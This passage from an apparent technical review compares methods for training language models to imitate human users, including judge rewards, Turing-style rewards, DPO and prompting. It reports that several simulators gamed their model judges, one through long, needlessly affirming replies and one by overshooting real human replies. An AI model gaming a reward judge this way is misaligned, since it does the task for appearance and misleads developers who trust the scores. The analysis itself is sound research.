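The choice of measure also affects how models rank, even within one kind of conversation. UserLM, which was trained on data from WildChat, had by far the lowest perplexity on WildChat users. But Wu and colleagues' benchmark, which includes chats adapted from WildChat, measures agreement by how well a model makes the same points as the real user's reply. On those chats, UserLM scored 2.5, below the original Qwen3-8B at 3.9 and HumanLM at 6.1.

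Zhou and colleagues' results show that neither Naous's model nor Wu's is a general-purpose simulated person, but they don't refute the claims Naous and Wu made about their own data. Zhou and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on a separate collection of human conversations, which would test whether the two models failed because of their training data or their small size.

### What happens when a model judges the match

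HumanLM's training used a language model to judge how well a reply matched the real one. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, compared this kind of reward with training directly on the real replies. They used about 11,000 everyday conversations written by people and a small post-trained model, Qwen2.5-3B. The judge scored each simulated reply on whether it had the same meaning as the real one and included all its information. Two people then chose between real and simulated replies in 100 conversations without knowing which was which.

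| | Average log-probability of real replies | Simulated reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Trained on real replies | −1.72 | 47.3% |
| Trained on real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.8% |
| Rewarded by judge | −4.4 | 0% |
| Rewarded by judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the probability the model assigned to people's real replies fell, and nobody preferred the simulated ones. The model had learned to write long, accommodating messages full of needless affirmation, although nobody had rewarded it for being pleasant. A long reply is more likely to include everything in the real one, and a small judge model may fail to detect that it sounds odd. Some positivity bias could therefore come from a judge's weaknesses rather than from a preference for politeness.

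Reasoning made the results better or worse depending on the reward. For the third row of the table, the model wrote down some thoughts and then received a higher reward the more probable those thoughts made the real reply. Averaged over possible thoughts z, this reward can't exceed the true log-probability of the reply y in the conversation x:

average of log p(y | x, z) ≤ log p(y | x)

Increasing the left side therefore raises a lower limit on the quantity that matters. Step-by-step reasoning had made GPT-4o's predictions about gambles too rational, but this result suggests that reasoning can improve imitation when training rewards it for predicting people. The evidence is stronger for the log-probabilities than for the human choices, because the gap between 47.3% and 49.8% could easily arise by chance in 100 conversations.

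This judge was easy to exploit because it was the same 3-billion-parameter model the researchers were training, and because β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, was only 0.001. Wu and colleagues used a stronger judge, and people confirmed some of the improvement. But they didn't report the likelihood their model assigned to real replies, so it may also have become worse at predicting people's words.

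### Rewarding replies that pass for real

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead asked the judge which of two replies, one real and one simulated, was more likely to be real, given the person's earlier messages. The judge answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 most strongly favored the simulated reply. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on real replies, then trained it with rewards for high ratings. Ratings above 5 earned no more reward than a 5, because in early runs the model had learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

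Participants recruited online then took the same test, with 600 judgments for each model and type of text:

| Simulated reply chosen as real | Chats with AI | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on real replies | 49% | 41% |
| Then rewarded for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Then rewarded for passing as real | 57% | 50% |

Wang and colleagues count the 57% as the best result for chats, but the ideal is 50%, as in the Turing test, and the model that had only been fine-tuned came closer to it. The margin of error is about five points, so 57% is just above what perfect imitation should produce. A model judge also rated the 57% model's chat replies as more specific to the conversation and the person than the person's own replies, so the cap on the reward apparently didn't prevent overshooting. On Reddit, both kinds of reward improved on fine-tuning alone, bringing the win rate close to 50%.

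Some of the benefit carried over to conversations about tasks, which none of the models had trained on. The average rating in these conversations rose from 3.3 after fine-tuning to 3.9 with the reward for passing as real, on a scale where 4 meant the judge couldn't decide. The researchers didn't measure whether the simulated users achieved their goals, so it is unclear whether this model would have done better than UserLM on τ-bench.

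Kang and colleagues point out that a simulator can best fool a judge who sees one pair at a time by giving the most human-looking reply every time, which removes all variety. They propose a classifier trained on whole collections of real and simulated replies and retrained whenever the simulator changes.

The arithmetic supports them. With equal numbers of real and simulated replies, an ideal classifier's odds that reply x is real are p(x)/q(x), where p is people's share and q the simulator's. If the reward is the logarithm of these odds, the simulator's average reward is

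Σ q(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) ) = −D(q‖p)

This is at most zero, and is zero only when the simulator's shares equal people's. For the simulator with too many patient customers, the reward would be 1.55 for an angry reply, 0.55 for a curt one and −0.45 for a patient one. The reward is higher for replies the simulator gives too rarely, so it has to change as the simulator improves, which isn't possible with a fixed judge.

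### Preference training with real replies

DPO could also serve imitation, at least in theory. Suppose a developer pairs each real customer's reply with one from the simulator π0, and always marks the real one as preferred. Given two replies, the odds that the first is the real one are p(x1)/π0(x1) divided by p(x2)/π0(x2). In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, this corresponds to a reward of log(p(x)/π0(x)). Putting it into the tilt formula gives

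π*(x) = π0(x) · ( p(x) / π0(x) )^(1/β) / Z

When β is 1, π0 cancels out and the trained model matches people exactly. With a smaller β, it overcorrects:

| | Patient | Curt | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator before DPO | 78.4% | 17.3% | 4.2% |
| β = 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| β = 0.5 | 17.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| β = 0.1 | almost 0% | 0.02% | 99.98% |

Anger is the clearest sign that a reply came from a real customer, because the simulator rarely produces it. A small β would therefore turn a simulator that is much too patient into one that is almost always furious. These calculations, like the earlier ones with this formula, assume unlimited data and perfect training. They show that preference methods have no built-in bias towards pleasantness, but that always choosing the human reply isn't enough to make a simulator accurate.

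### Keeping the variety of a base model

Other methods try to make a model useful without losing the base model's spread of answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes post-training meant to make a model cover the whole range of plausible answers and adapt to examples in the prompt. On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, models trained this way had a lower loss than their base versions in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was about the same in ten comparisons, better in three and worse in two. On free-text tasks, they matched their base versions in 28 comparisons, did better in four and worse in one.

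It also gave the best-calibrated probabilities in nine of 15 cases, whereas the usual instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base models in all ten of their cases. This is strong evidence that post-training doesn't have to make a model overconfident. However, the improvement over base models is mostly in the probabilities. These tests also don't show how such a model would behave over a long conversation.

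Verbalized sampling, the method the paper on typicality bias is named after, needs no training. The user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program then draws one. This can bring out answers that a model almost never gives when asked for just one, as it did with Llama 3.3's lists of travel destinations. Researchers still have to check the probabilities against human data.

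Kang and colleagues also tested their proposed "tandem", in which a post-trained model chooses among a base model's replies. The post-trained model cannot rewrite them, so every word comes from the base model. In their tests, the tandem's messages were about as similar to human text as the base model's and almost as varied.

The tandem also did better than either kind of model alone at matching what people's turns do, such as giving information or making a request. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, it scored 0.088 for single turns, while the other large models scored between 0.119 and 0.195. For sequences of three turns, it scored 0.280, and the next best scored 0.321. Base models had no clear advantage on these measures, so the selecting model seems to add something they lack.

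The result depends on how the post-trained model chooses among the base model's replies. Suppose half of an airline's real customers are patient, and the base model writes eight possible customer replies with the right probabilities. If the selector picks a patient reply whenever there is one, 99.6% of the simulated customers will be patient, because all eight replies will be impatient only once in 256 times. The high similarity to human text suggests that Kang and colleagues' selector didn't do this, but they tested single messages from Reddit, chatbots and booking services, not angry customers. They also suggest that the selector could filter out harmful content, but a strict filter might remove the anger that a developer wants to simulate.

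They are exploring a better rule for knowledge that the simulated person might not have. If the selector estimates that 10% of people with a certain background know a fact, it randomly accepts 10% of the replies that use it. This keeps the simulated population varied and could reduce hyper-accuracy, which base models also show. The rule's success would depend on how well the selector estimates what people know.

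### What prompting can fix

Most people who simulate users can change only the prompt, because they don't have a base model and can't train one. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after mistakes.

| | Standard prompt | New prompt | People |
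|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a polite word | 44% | 28% | 11% |
| Words in the first two turns | 43% | 38% | 32% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 7% | 13% | 6% |
| Turns with a long dash | 59% | 73% | 1.7% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Turns changing approach | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Calibration error | 0.18 | 0.29 | |
| User-Sim Index | 70.9 | 64.6 | |

The new prompt made the customers less polite and slower to give details, as intended. But it made them too uncertain, and they expressed less emotion despite the instruction to show frustration.

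About four of the 6.3 points lost on the index come from reactions to errors, where the score fell from 73.6 to 50.1. That component is very sensitive to rare behaviour because the Dice coefficient depends on ratios. Expressing emotion in 0.7% of turns instead of 1.3% lowers the score for that feature by 30 points, though the difference is fewer than one turn in 100. Part of the decline may reflect the scoring more than the quality of the simulation. The rise in calibration error is harder to attribute to scoring, because the agent's success rate moved further from its rate with people. The experiment used one prompt, one model and 50 tasks. It shows that fixing known faults can create new ones, but Zhou and colleagues don't claim that prompting can never work.

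Naous and colleagues had similar trouble imitating style. They tried several prompts telling GPT-4o to split its request over several turns, keep its messages short and make occasional typing errors, and picked the best one. The detector still gave its messages only a 3% chance of being written by a human.

Prompting helped more when Suh and colleagues trained assistants with simulated users. On WildBench, an assistant trained with a plain role-playing simulator satisfied 53.6% of the judges' criteria. That rose to 56.6% when each conversation opened with a real user's message, and to 57.7% when the prompt also varied the user's character, for example by making some users impatient. The assistant trained with the simulator fine-tuned on real messages reached 61.5%, so better prompts alone closed about half of the gap.
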